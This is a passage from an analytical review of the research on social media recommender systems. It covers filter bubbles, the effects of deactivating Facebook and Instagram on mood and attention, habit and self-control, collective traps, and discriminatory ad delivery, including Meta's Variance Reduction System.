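Many researchers have concluded that filter bubbles are rarer than people feared because users mostly choose their own sources, and the studies of YouTube support this. Hosseinmardi and colleagues classed only 1.1 per cent of the viewing histories they sampled as mostly far-right and about 66 per cent as centrist, and the most partisan viewers watched more partisan content than the recommender would have led them to. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, people chose like-minded videos only 4 to 5 percentage points more often than they would have by picking at random, so demand for one-sided viewing seems limited too.

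Other researchers reply that these studies measure the wrong kind of narrowing. Slant describes only the political part of an information diet, which is very small for most people. A football fan whose feed contains no news isn't in a political bubble by this measure, but he may not know an election is on. On X, ranking removed more than half of the posts from news organisations in 2023. Yu and colleagues also argue that averages understate the importance of the few people who consume mostly one-sided content, because these people are unusually active in politics.

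The first view is more convincing about politics in the narrow sense. Levy found that Facebook's algorithm filtered opposing outlets, but there is little evidence that recommenders trap large numbers of ordinary people on one side. The critics are right that this does not address the loss of news. But in their own best experiment, users skipped much of the news they were offered, so the recommender is at most part of the cause.

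### Does variety do people any good?

None of these studies shows that consuming more varied content makes users better off. Holtz and colleagues did not try to measure welfare. They cite research in which Spotify users with more diverse listening were less likely to leave and more likely to become paying subscribers, but this is a correlation, and keen listeners may explore more.

The political benefits that researchers have found are small, and some go to other people. Levy's participants became slightly less hostile to their opponents, which may benefit the opponents more than the participants. Yu and colleagues found that extra news had no effect on political participation, the accuracy of beliefs, polarization or support for democratic norms, though a month may be too short to change these. Variety can also be unpleasant, and the rule that added news to people's feeds slightly worsened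 their reported experience.

The kind of variety also matters. Levy contrasts his result with an earlier experiment on Twitter in which following accounts that shared opposing views produced a backlash, perhaps because opinionated public figures are more irritating than news outlets. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain said of the experiment on hostile posts on X that changes to ideological exposure "often do little", while changes aimed at animosity have measurable effects.

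Yu and colleagues defend showing people more news on other grounds. They compare a feed that gives people only what they click on to a kitchen that serves ice cream for breakfast, and argue that democracy needs informed voters whether or not they enjoy becoming informed. This is a reasonable argument for news, but not for variety in general. If Ben would rather watch eight cooking videos than two, it is hard to see whom he harms. A recommender that made him watch more sport would raise the entropy of his viewing without doing him any obvious good.

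## Mood, attention and self-control: what happens when people use platforms less

The time people spend on a feed may affect their mood and concentration more than the variety of what they see there. Most experiments on cognitive well-being therefore change how much people use a platform. Researchers pay some users to leave or cut their hours, and compare them with users who carry on much as before.

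### Four weeks without Facebook

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid American users to deactivate their Facebook accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Users were first asked how much they would want for this, and the median answer was about $100. The main sample was limited to people who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and would deactivate their accounts for $102 or less, so it left out those who valued Facebook most.

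Leaving Facebook raised an index of subjective well-being by 0.09 SD. It also reduced news knowledge by 0.19 SD and political polarization by 0.16 SD, though Cunningham pointed out that the polarization result depends heavily on one survey item. People spent some of the freed time watching television alone and some with friends and family. Afterwards they used Facebook less than the control group, and they wanted less money to leave again.

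The lower price may mean that people had overestimated what Facebook was worth to them, as Allcott and colleagues suggest. It could also mean that their habit had faded, which wouldn't show that they had been wrong to value Facebook more highly before.

### Thirty-five thousand users in 2020

Two of the same economists led a much larger experiment before the 2020 presidential election, as part of the Meta project that also tested the chronological feed. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) covers 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. On each platform, a randomly chosen 27 per cent could earn $150 by staying away for six weeks, while the rest could earn $25 for staying away for only the first week.

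The experiment therefore measured the effect of five extra weeks of deactivation. Since everyone had agreed to deactivate, the two groups had similar reasons to think the researchers expected them to feel better. After the election, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. In the table, a positive effect on mood always means an improvement.

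| Effect of leaving | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the platform's app, minutes a day | −37 | −20 |
| Time on all phone apps, minutes a day | −9 | About 0 |
| Happiness | +0.064 SD | +0.044 SD |
| Depression | +0.039 SD | +0.026 SD |
| Anxiety | +0.028 SD | +0.024 SD |
| All three together | +0.060 SD | +0.041 SD |

The combined effect of leaving Facebook is very unlikely to be due to chance. The Instagram effect is statistically significant on its own, but not after correcting for the project's 61 registered outcomes.

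Both effects are small. Leaving Facebook moved the average user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. This effect is 22 per cent as large as the average effect of psychological interventions such as mindfulness training, and the Instagram effect is 15 per cent as large. However, the dip in the control groups' mood around the election was also small, at 0.07 to 0.09 SD, and leaving either platform offset more than half of it.

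The phone records suggest that people who quit a platform mostly switch to other apps rather than going outside and seeing their friends. Those who left Instagram spent as much time on their phones as before, using TikTok, YouTube and other apps instead. Those who left Facebook spent about three quarters of the freed time on other apps. The 2018 experiment found a larger shift to offline activities, but it relied on what participants remembered doing.

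The Instagram effect was largest among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 SD, while the Facebook effect came mainly from people over 35. Allcott and colleagues had not planned these comparisons, and the Instagram effects did not differ significantly across age and sex groups. The result for young women fits a common worry about Instagram, but it needs to be replicated.

Fewer than 1 per cent of the people Meta invited completed the experiment. Those who agreed to leave for $25 a week probably got less from the platform than those who refused. If so, the average user would gain less from leaving than these participants did, or might be worse off.

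### Facebook arrives on campus

Someone who leaves Instagram alone still has friends who use it, and may miss their parties. To find out what happens when a whole community adopts a platform, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, looked at Facebook's early years. Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and opened at one college after another until the general public could join in September 2006. The researchers combined the dates for 775 colleges with 17 rounds of a national survey of students' health. In its simplest form, the method is

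effect = change in mental health at colleges that got Facebook − change over the same period at colleges still without it

The subtraction removes permanent differences between colleges and any national event that affected all students equally. By this method, Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, equivalent to raising the share of students with depression from 25 to 27 per cent.

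Braghieri and colleagues think students felt worse because they compared themselves with their peers. The effect was stronger among students who lived off campus, had less money or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. Students also changed their beliefs about how much their peers drank. The researchers found no significant evidence that the harm came from disruptive internet use.

The method assumes that mental health would have changed by the same amount everywhere if Facebook had not existed. Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, doubts this, because elite universities got Facebook first and many community colleges got it last. Students at the first group of colleges already had worse mental health before Facebook arrived, by about as much as Facebook's estimated effect. Without that group, the estimate falls to 0.059 SD and is no longer significant. The estimate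 is also not significant when the last group is excluded.

The researchers replied that leaving out the first colleges could understate the effect, since their students were at higher risk and had Facebook for longest. Eckles, who used to work for Facebook and Twitter, answered that a difference in risk is another reason to doubt that the groups would have changed in parallel. Eckles's point seems right, though the fall from 0.085 to 0.059 could be chance. The paper also compares students at the same college who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time. This comparison doesn't assume that the colleges would have changed in parallel, but it has other problems.

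The study is still useful evidence because it covers whole communities, which experiments on scattered individuals cannot. It is much weaker support for Braghieri and colleagues' calculation, made under strong assumptions, that Facebook explains about 24 per cent of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades.

### Time that people did not mean to spend

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) measures whether people use platforms more than they want to, which none of the studies above does. It uses economists' definition of addiction, which combines habit, where use today increases use tomorrow, with a self-control problem, where a person plans to use something less but gives in when the time comes.

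In 2020, researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an Android app that timed their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from this use. The group cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still spending 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which is evidence that this use is habit-forming.

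Other randomly chosen participants could use the app to set daily limits that took effect the next day. Nobody paid them to do this, but 89 per cent set limits, and use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. On average, people were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. People with perfect self-control would have no reason to pay, because they could limit their use without it.

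Allcott, Gentzkow and Song then fitted a model of how people decide how long to spend on the apps, and used it to calculate how much people would use them without self-control problems. They conclude that these problems cause 31 per cent of use, or 48 minutes a day, which is more than double the reduction that the limits achieved. Participants underestimated their future use and so may have set their limits too loosely, which would explain part of the difference. The 31 per cent figure depends on the model as well as the experiment.

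Participants also varied widely around the average. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of them and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. About 42 per cent of people did not want to change how much they used their phones.

The total behind the 31 per cent includes web browsers, which people use for shopping and train times as well as for social media, so the figure is not the share of scrolling that an algorithm causes. The participants were volunteers, and the surveys guided them through setting limits that matched their own goals. People who had to find the tool in a settings menu would probably have used it less. But the estimate went up when the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the American population.

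Using platforms less improved attention more clearly than mood. The payments raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people reported concentrating better and being less easily distracted. The effects on happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were not significant.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs each person $4.62 over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across all American users. That is only 28 cents per unwanted hour, which is plausible if most unwanted time is only slightly unwanted. Someone who means to watch videos for an hour but watches for 90 minutes loses almost nothing from the sixty-first minute, and perhaps not much from the ninetieth.

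By comparison, estimates of a single platform's total benefit to Americans range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year. On these figures, people overuse social media but are still better off with it.

### Paying for everyone to leave

Economists usually estimate such benefits by asking people how much they would need to be paid to leave a platform while everyone else stays. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, argue that this is the wrong comparison if other people's use makes being absent unpleasant.

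In a 2023 study of more than 1,000 American college students, TikTok users wanted an average of $55 to stop using it for four weeks, and Instagram users wanted $47. The students had a reason to answer honestly. They might later receive a real, randomly drawn offer, but only if their answers showed that they would accept it, so asking for too much could mean missing an offer they would have liked.

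The researchers then asked about a deal in which all participating students at the university, including the person answering, would leave together. This time users were willing to pay an average of $24 for the group to leave TikTok and $6 for it to leave Instagram.

Both answers can be true of the same person. Suppose that a student's well-being is zero when nobody at her university uses the platform. The other values then follow from the two averages:

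value of staying on = well-being on the platform while others use it − well-being off it while others use it

value of the platform's existence = well-being on the platform while others use it − well-being when nobody uses it

For TikTok, the second value is −$24, so being on it along with everybody else is worth −$24 to her. The first value is $55, so being the only one off it must be worth −$24 − $55 = −$79.

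| The average user's well-being | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses it | $0 | $0 |
| She and the others use it | −$24 | −$6 |
| The others use it and she does not | −$79 | −$53 |
| What she would want for leaving alone | $55 | $47 |

The $55 in the last row is what this student saves by avoiding something worse, but an economist who had only that row would conclude that TikTok benefits her by $55. If TikTok made absence $10 more painful, she would want $65 to leave, and her measured benefit would rise although nobody was better off. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that companies have a reason to do this. Their example is Apple's green bubbles, which mark messages from people without an iPhone and may increase iPhone sales by making it embarrassing not to have one.

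This also goes further than the two-selves model, in which people who foresee their own behaviour never keep using a platform that harms them. Here, a perfectly rational user with perfect self-control keeps using a platform that harms her because her only alternative is to be left out.

In *Product market traps in social media* (2026), the same researchers report that 83 per cent of students who did not use TikTok would also pay to have everyone leave it. Among users who wished everyone could leave, the most common main reason for staying was fear of missing out, named by 76 per cent of the Instagram group and 40 per cent of the TikTok group.

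TikTok users still wanted $39 to leave if all the other participating students had already been asked to leave, which complicates the account of the platform as a trap. They would also pay $24 for everyone to leave. Together, these figures suggest that the average user would be happiest if her fellow students left and she stayed. Bursztyn and colleagues link this to evidence that people value things more when others are excluded. Another possible explanation is that students enjoy strangers' videos but dislike their classmates' use of TikTok, in which case they would give up their own feed only to stop their classmates from using it. The comparison is rough because classmates who have been asked to leave might not do so.

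To test whether people simply dislike seeing others on their phones, the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps. Students valued the existence of these apps highly, and only 5 per cent would have preferred a world without them. This rules out a general flaw in the method, but irritation with phone use could still be part of the explanation, because few people look at map apps for long when they are with others.

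Plain survey answers give a less consistent picture. While 60 per cent of TikTok users would pay for everyone to leave, only 33 per cent said they would prefer a world without TikTok. For Instagram, 46 per cent would pay for everyone to leave and 57 per cent would prefer a world without it. Only about half of the students who started the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and on average they thought there was about a 45 per cent chance that the large-scale Instagram deactivation would happen. Those who thought it more likely put an even lower value on Instagram's existence, so disbelief probably doesn't explain the result.

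The dollar amounts are therefore uncertain and describe one group of young adults. But the logic does not depend on the exact amounts, and it undermines a standard argument for using engagement as a measure of welfare. By the same logic, experiments on individuals might underestimate the benefit of using platforms less, because anyone who leaves alone gains free time but loses touch with people who stay.

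### Short videos and attention

The evidence about attention is mostly correlational. *Feeds, Feelings, and Focus* (Nguyen et al., 2025), a meta-analysis in Psychological Bulletin, combined 71 studies of short-form video with 98,299 participants. Heavier use was associated with poorer cognition, with an average correlation of −0.34. The correlation was −0.38 for attention and −0.41 for inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulse. The correlation with mental health was weaker, at −0.21.

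A correlation of −0.34 means that, of two people picked at random, the heavier user will have the poorer cognition about 61 per cent of the time, assuming bell-shaped distributions. That is a noticeable difference, but it does not show that the videos caused it. People who find it hard to concentrate may choose very short videos. Bad sleep or a stressful job could also cause both more scrolling and worse concentration.

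Self-reports add another problem. Someone who says he cannot stop scrolling will probably also say he is easily distracted, partly because the two questions are so similar. Combining more studies does not help if they all share this weakness.

The 2020 deactivation experiment shows how badly studies without random assignment can mislead. Allcott and colleagues used their own data to calculate what they would have concluded if they had only compared heavy users with light users, or the same people at different times. Both methods gave wrong answers in unpredictable directions, sometimes making a harmful effect look beneficial or a beneficial one look harmful.

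In the experiment reported in *Blocking Mobile Internet on Smartphones Improves Sustained Attention, Mental Health, and Subjective Well-Being*, Castelo and colleagues (2025) used an app to block all internet access on 467 people's phones for two weeks, with some participants starting two weeks later than others. Calls and text messages still worked, and participants could go online on a computer. The block improved mental health, well-being and performance on a computer test of sustained attention. The improvement in attention was about as large as the effect of being ten years younger.

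The attention test is this experiment's main strength because it doesn't rely on people's opinions of themselves. Castelo and colleagues also reported a widely quoted result, that 91 per cent of participants improved on at least one of the three outcomes. This is weaker evidence than the averages for the two groups, because 87.5 per cent would have improved on at least one by chance if the block had done nothing and each outcome had been equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others.

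Participants also knew whether their internet was blocked, and many did not keep the block on throughout. It is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from losing feeds rather than from losing email, news, games and shopping.

### Are the average effects too small to matter?

Some psychologists believe that the alarm about mental health is out of proportion to the evidence. *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. If we picked two of these adolescents at random, the heavier user would be the less happy one about 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if technology use and well-being were unrelated.

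Odgers (2024), in the Nature review *The Great Rewiring*, adds that where studies find a link over time, existing problems often seem to lead young people to use social media more or differently, rather than the reverse. If so, restricting their access could distract from whatever is making them unhappy, or cut some of them off from support.

The experiments partly support this. Allcott and colleagues reviewed seven earlier trials in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The estimates ranged from 0.02 SD, in a trial with 151 people, to 0.47 SD, in one with 140. With 140 people in two equal groups, an effect must reach about 0.33 SD to be statistically significant, unless the researchers can adjust for earlier mood. When small trials are published because they found an effect, their estimates will therefore tend to be too large. The average of the seven, weighted by precision,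 was 0.11 SD, about twice the effects in the far larger 2020 experiment.

Those who take the harm more seriously reply that a small average effect can still matter to many people. If a quarter of users have symptoms severe enough to count as depression, and everyone's mood improves by 0.06 SD, about two in every hundred users will fall below that threshold. On a platform with hundreds of millions of users, that would be millions of people. The average may also combine a large harm to some people with a benefit to others, and the result for young women on Instagram is weak evidence of this.

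Both sides can accept the 2020 estimates, since they disagree mostly about what those estimates leave out. Five weeks away from Facebook or Instagram now seems unlikely to greatly improve the average adult's mood. However, none of the deactivation experiments tested the effects of growing up with social media, and the largest excluded everyone under 18. Allcott and colleagues suggest that teenagers may form habits more easily and be less aware of their self-control problems, but may also benefit more from contact with friends. The evidence that people use platforms more than they want to is stronger than the evidence that this use lowers their mood, and people can reasonably want an hour of their day back even if losing it does not make them depressed.

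### Less use is not less personalisation

Quitting a platform removes friends' messages, photographs to envy and a way of avoiding work as well as the ranking algorithm, so studies of quitting can't isolate the algorithm's effect. Facebook had profiles and lists of friends in 2004 but no news feed, so if it harmed the students in the college study, it did so without personalised ranking. The estimated harm is at least as large as the gain from leaving Facebook in 2020, when an algorithm ordered the feed.

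The Instagram experiment has the opposite problem, because it could have missed a harm that personalised feeds share. People who left Instagram spent the time on other apps, several of which also personalise what they show, so the experiment largely compared one personalised feed with others.

Only experiments that keep people on a platform and change the feed can isolate the effect of personalisation. Turning X's ranking on or off had no detectable effect on well-being, and neither did the five rules in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. In one trial, hiding toxic posts made people lonelier. These results make it harder to blame ranking for low mood, at least over a few weeks or months. They are much weaker evidence about self-control, because a person's mood can stay the same even when she spends an hour on the platform that she had meant to spend on something else.

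Allcott and colleagues separate engaging features from addictive ones, as the two-selves model does. By their test, people choosing in advance would want more of an engaging feature but none of an addictive one. Researchers could apply this test to ranking by offering people daily limits and checking whether those with a ranked feed set stricter limits than those with a chronological feed.

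## Fair access: who is shown jobs, housing, education and an audience

People who scroll too much can set themselves a limit, but they can do nothing about a job advertisement they are never shown. Advertising platforms decide who sees an advertisement partly by predicting who will respond, much as feeds rank posts. Advertisers also bid against each other for each viewer, so price affects who sees the advertisement too.

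### How a neutral advertiser gets a skewed audience

When Facebook has room for an advertisement in someone's feed, it holds an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. Usually the advertiser sets a budget and Facebook does the bidding. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula. The advertisement with the highest total value wins, where

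total value = bid × predicted chance that this user acts + quality score

Suppose an employer bids $2 per click and asks Facebook to show a job advertisement to men and women alike. There are 1,000 men and 1,000 women, each with one available slot, and quality scores are zero. The platform estimates that each man has a 3 per cent chance of clicking, so the advertisement is worth 6 cents in the auction for his slot. The best rival offers for men are spread evenly between 0 and 10 cents, so the employer wins 600 of the men's slots. All the numbers are invented, and the table varies only those for women.

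| What differs for women | Predicted clicks | Highest rival offer | Women who see it | Women's share of viewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3% | 10 cents | 600 | 50% |
| Lower predicted clicks | 2% | 10 cents | 400 | 40% |
| More expensive to reach | 3% | 12 cents | 500 | 45% |
| Both | 2% | 12 cents | 333 | 36% |
| Higher predicted clicks, but much more expensive | 3.3% | 15 cents | 440 | 42% |

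The employer's instructions are the same in every row. In the third row, a bid of $4 would win every slot and reach both groups equally, so an advertiser can sometimes remove the skew by bidding more. In the last row, women are more likely than men to click but see the advertisement less often.

In *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), Lambrecht and Tucker report that Facebook showed their advertisement for careers in science and technology mostly to men, although it had more female users and women were more likely to click. They suggested an explanation similar to the one in the last row: other advertisers' demand for women had raised the price of reaching them.

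### Bodybuilders, lumberjacks and invisible pictures

In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested the price explanation by running the same advertisement with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55 per cent men at the lowest budgets and under 45 per cent men at the highest. This would be expected if women cost more to reach, though the researchers could not see rival bids.

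The researchers then varied the content of the advertisements while keeping the budget and target audience the same. A bodybuilding advertisement reached an audience more than 75 per cent male, and a cosmetics advertisement reached one more than 90 per cent female. The picture caused most of the difference. When the researchers swapped the pictures halfway through, the audiences reversed within an hour, although men and women kept clicking at about the same rates as before.

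To test whether the difference in audiences depended on viewers' reactions, Ali and colleagues made some pictures 98 per cent transparent, so that people saw a white square but software could still read the image. Among all US users, the audience for the invisible "masculine" pictures was still about 60 per cent male, compared with 45 per cent for the "feminine" ones. Facebook was evidently classifying the pictures automatically and predicting who would like them. The predictions may have been accurate, since they presumably drew on what men and women had clicked before.

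Real job advertisements showed the same pattern. The audience reached was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white for lumber jobs, 85 per cent female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75 per cent Black for taxi driver jobs. The advertisements all ran at the same time with the same budget and target audience, so competition from other advertisers cannot explain why the audiences differed between jobs. For housing advertisements, the proportion of Black viewers ranged from about 51 to 72 per cent. Ali and colleagues warned that their results described only the advertisements they had run.

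### Equal qualifications

A defender of Facebook could argue that few women are qualified lumberjacks, and the law may accept qualifications as a legitimate reason for a skewed audience. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) therefore measured only the skew that qualifications could not justify. Suppose two companies both want delivery drivers, but one employs mostly men and the other mostly women. If the platform shows the first company's advertisement more to men and the second's more to women, qualifications do not explain the difference.

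With this method, the researchers found a statistically significant gender skew on Facebook but not on LinkedIn. The Facebook skew is better evidence of a problem than the lumberjack result, and LinkedIn's result suggests that a company can sell job advertisements without such a skew. Facebook's predictions could still have been right, because men and women with the same qualifications may prefer different employers.

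The campaign group Global Witness obtained more striking figures without this control. Men were 96 per cent of the people shown its advertisement for mechanics, and women were 95 per cent of those shown its advertisement for nursery nurses. Some of that gap probably reflects who has trained for the work. European equality bodies have nevertheless ruled against Meta, Facebook's owner. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided in February 2025 that Meta should have monitored and corrected its algorithm, as Dotto reported for CNN. France's rights watchdog found indirect sex discrimination that October, a ruling that Meta rejected, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

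Later research turned to education. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) looks for racial skew in advertisements for colleges. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) summarises the evidence as showing that predatory colleges' advertisements were more likely to reach Black users than white users. Here, seeing the advertisement causes the harm, so a group can be harmed by too much exposure as well as too little.

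The Equal Rights Center, a civil-rights group, sued Meta in Washington, D.C., in February 2025, alleging that it steers for-profit colleges' advertisements towards Black users and public non-profit colleges' advertisements towards white users. The court refused to dismiss the case that July, according to *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising*, an account by the Washington Lawyers' Committee, which represents the plaintiff. The ruling allows the case to continue but does not decide whether the allegations are true.

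### Bias learned from quick choices

Predictions of what people will click can be accurate and still reflect prejudices they would disown. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport, Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2023) starts from psychological research in which snap decisions tend to be more prejudiced than slow ones. An algorithm that learns from snap decisions will therefore overestimate how much its users want to favour their own group. In the paper's laboratory experiment, algorithms trained on more automatic choices were more biased.

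The team also audited two Facebook systems in the United States and India. People react to posts in the news feed quickly, but they usually think a little before accepting a suggested friend. The news feed was biased against posts by friends from other groups. White users, for example, were less likely to see posts by their Black friends. The team detected no bias in the friend suggestions. The two systems differ in many other ways, so the audit alone cannot show that the speed of users' reactions caused the difference in bias, but the laboratory result makes that explanation more plausible.

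If the explanation also holds for advertising, platforms could reduce skew by learning from completed job applications instead of clicks. Ali and colleagues optimised their job advertisements for clicks, so they may have found more skew than an employer who paid for applications would get. But applications are much rarer than clicks, so a system has less to learn from, and stereotypes also influence where people apply.

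### Meta's settlement with the Justice Department

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta over housing advertisements, alleging that its delivery algorithms relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex. Meta settled. According to the Justice Department's page on the case, it paid $115,054, then the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act. It also agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System. Meta announced the system's launch for housing ads in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) and promised to extend it to ads for jobs and credit.

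The system compares an advertisement's viewers so far with its eligible audience, meaning recently active users who fit the advertiser's criteria. The measure is

variance = ½ × sum over groups of |group's share of all advertisement views in the eligible audience − group's share of this advertisement's views|

In the second row of the auction table, men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, but 60 per cent of viewers are men and 40 per cent are women. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10 per cent. A machine-learning model then adjusts the bids for individual users to bring each group's share of viewers closer to its share of the eligible audience. The model receives a numerical summary of each user but not the user's race or gender. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that, if the system works, the effect is the same as if it had used those characteristics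 directly.

The settlement sets targets for how many housing advertisements must have low variance. Guidehouse's *Meta VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), the outside reviewer's fifth report, covers May to August 2024, and the table gives its figures for advertisements with more than 1,000 views. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

| Variance | Required share of advertisements | Achieved |
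|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, including those for smaller advertisements. But Guidehouse, which Meta pays, worked from totals that Meta supplied and ran no advertisements of its own, so its report is a better check on Meta's calculations than on what users saw. The targets are also fairly loose, since an advertisement that 600 men and 400 women see once each just meets the 10 per cent threshold.

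Imana and colleagues also point out that the measure counts views rather than people, so showing an advertisement once to 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as perfect equality. They add that it gives every advertisement equal weight, however many views it receives. In a sample of political advertisements, which the researchers used as a stand-in, the 19 per cent with the most views accounted for 79 per cent of all views. Meta could in theory meet a target of 81 per cent of advertisements by adjusting only the smaller ones, which would leave most views unaffected, though there is no evidence that it has done so.

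### Less skew, fewer viewers

Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by running 36 pairs of identical advertisements, each with a $20 budget for one day. They labelled one advertisement in each pair as housing, which switches the system on. In the 18 comparisons by race, variance was always above 10 per cent without the system. With it, variance was below 10 per cent in all 18 and below 5 per cent in 15. Variance by gender was mostly low even without the system.

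These figures make the system look somewhat better than it is. The researchers could not see the eligible audience, so they estimated its make-up from the average audience of the advertisements when the system was on, which necessarily puts those advertisements close to the target. But the change in who saw the advertisements does not depend on that estimate. For a hair product, Black users fell from 60–65 per cent of the audience to 43–44 per cent.

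With the system on, however, advertisements reached 9.8 per cent fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12 per cent. In four of six detailed comparisons using the hair-product advertisement, *both* groups saw it less. If an apartment advertisement became fairer in this way, fewer people in either group would hear about the apartment. The system takes a few hours to start working, so longer campaigns might have given different results.

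The system also had much less effect when the researchers labelled the hair-product advertisement as a job or credit offer. Black users then made up 55 to 60 per cent of viewers, closer to the result without the system. The settlement sets no targets for job or credit advertisements. This finding comes from a single advertisement shown to three audiences, but it is a reason not to assume the housing figures apply to jobs.

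Imana and colleagues then tried a simpler method. They divided the $20 equally between Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and ran a separate campaign for each group. In most comparisons, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person. Fairer delivery can therefore cost less than it does under Meta's system. However, platforms bar American advertisers from targeting such groups with housing, job or credit ads, so Meta would have to divide the budget itself.

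Corpus and Koenecke tried a similar budget split on Google in early 2025, for a state agency that wanted its small-business website to reach men and women equally. The split included users whose gender Google could not identify, as well as those labelled male or female. This reduced the skew towards men and cost less than targeting only by gender, though more than ignoring gender altogether. The two studies are consistent, because splitting a budget can cost less than Meta's system and still cost more than doing nothing.

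Corpus and Koenecke describe Meta's system as still operating in 2026, but according to the Justice Department, court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. Unless the court extended it, nobody outside Meta is now responsible for checking whether the company meets the housing targets. The Fair Housing Act still applies, but a new plaintiff would first have to detect a skew in who sees the advertisements, and Facebook does not report viewers' race.

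### Who gets an audience

For a musician or a video maker, an audience is an opportunity much like a job. Exposure can be very concentrated. In the Twitter feeds that Milli and colleagues audited, Elon Musk wrote about one in twelve ranked posts, though his account may have received special treatment.

Audience attention can also become concentrated without any favouritism. In a 2006 experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts, downloads of songs by little-known bands became more unequal when visitors to a website could see how often other people had downloaded each song. The most popular songs also differed between copies of the site that started out identical. Very good songs rarely failed and very bad ones rarely succeeded, but much of the remaining variation was due to luck. A system that learns from past engagement could magnify early luck in a similar way.

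*Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) proposes versions of a rule that makes exposure proportional to merit. This is more moderate than giving every creator the same exposure, since few people want a feed in which a careless video appears as often as a brilliant one. Ordinary ranking can be far from proportional. If one creator's posts have a 51 per cent chance of pleasing a viewer and another's have a 49 per cent chance, a feed with a single slot will always show the first creator's posts.

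Sharing the slot in proportion to merit would lower the success rate from 51 per cent to about 50 per cent (0.51² + 0.49²). If the chances were 80 and 20 per cent, the rate would fall from 80 to 68 per cent, and many more viewers would get something they didn't want. Fair exposure therefore lowers the success rate only slightly when creators are nearly equal, which is also when always giving the slot to one of them is hardest to justify.

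If a platform measures merit by predicted engagement, a newcomer whom the system has never tried may get a low score and stay unseen. X's boost for little-seen posts by small accounts is one way to reduce this problem. In Besbes and colleagues' model, a platform that plans far ahead loses very little engagement by trying out niche items.

Evidence from real platforms is also fairly encouraging. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019) described a test on LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters, in which the gender mix of the top results had to reflect that of the qualified candidates. The number of searches with representative results nearly tripled, with no significant change in business metrics. At Netflix, better recommendations moved viewing away from the biggest hits while total viewing rose. But LinkedIn was ranking job candidates, and Netflix's changes were not aimed at fairness, so neither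 result shows how much engagement a social media feed would lose if it made exposure proportional.

### The case for unequal delivery

Personalisation is often meant to show different things to different people. Ali and colleagues accept this for entertainment. Their advertisement for the year's best country albums went to an audience that was 80 per cent white, and the one for hip-hop went to an audience that was 13 per cent white. The system may simply have matched people with music they like. Equal delivery would have shown each advertisement to more people who didn't want it.

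The same can be true of jobs. Corpus and Koenecke cite research showing that if groups respond at different rates, equal delivery lowers performance even when every prediction is accurate. The size of the loss depends on the size of the difference. In the second row of the auction table, showing the ad to 600 men and 400 women produces 26 clicks, while showing it to 500 of each would produce 25, so the employer would lose one click and reach 100 more women. But if women clicked a tenth as often as men, moving from 900 men and 100 women to 500 of each would cut clicks by about 40 per cent, and an employer with a small budget might reasonably object.

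The evidence shows that skew arises even when the advertiser does not intend it, and that on Facebook differences in qualifications do not account for all of it. The split budgets also show that platforms have cheaper ways to reduce skew than the one Meta chose. But these experiments count views, people reached and clicks, not applications or hires. Some women who were not shown an advertisement may never have applied anyway, and so lost nothing, which means the experiments cannot show how many people missed a job they would have taken.

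Imana and colleagues suggest letting users switch off relevance predictions for housing, job and credit advertisements while keeping them for everything else. Someone looking for work could then see openings that the system would have predicted were irrelevant to her. This would not address the other cause of skew, which is competition between advertisers. If she is expensive to reach, an employer with a small budget will still be outbid by a cosmetics company.

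## What platforms measure for themselves, and what courts and regulators have brought out

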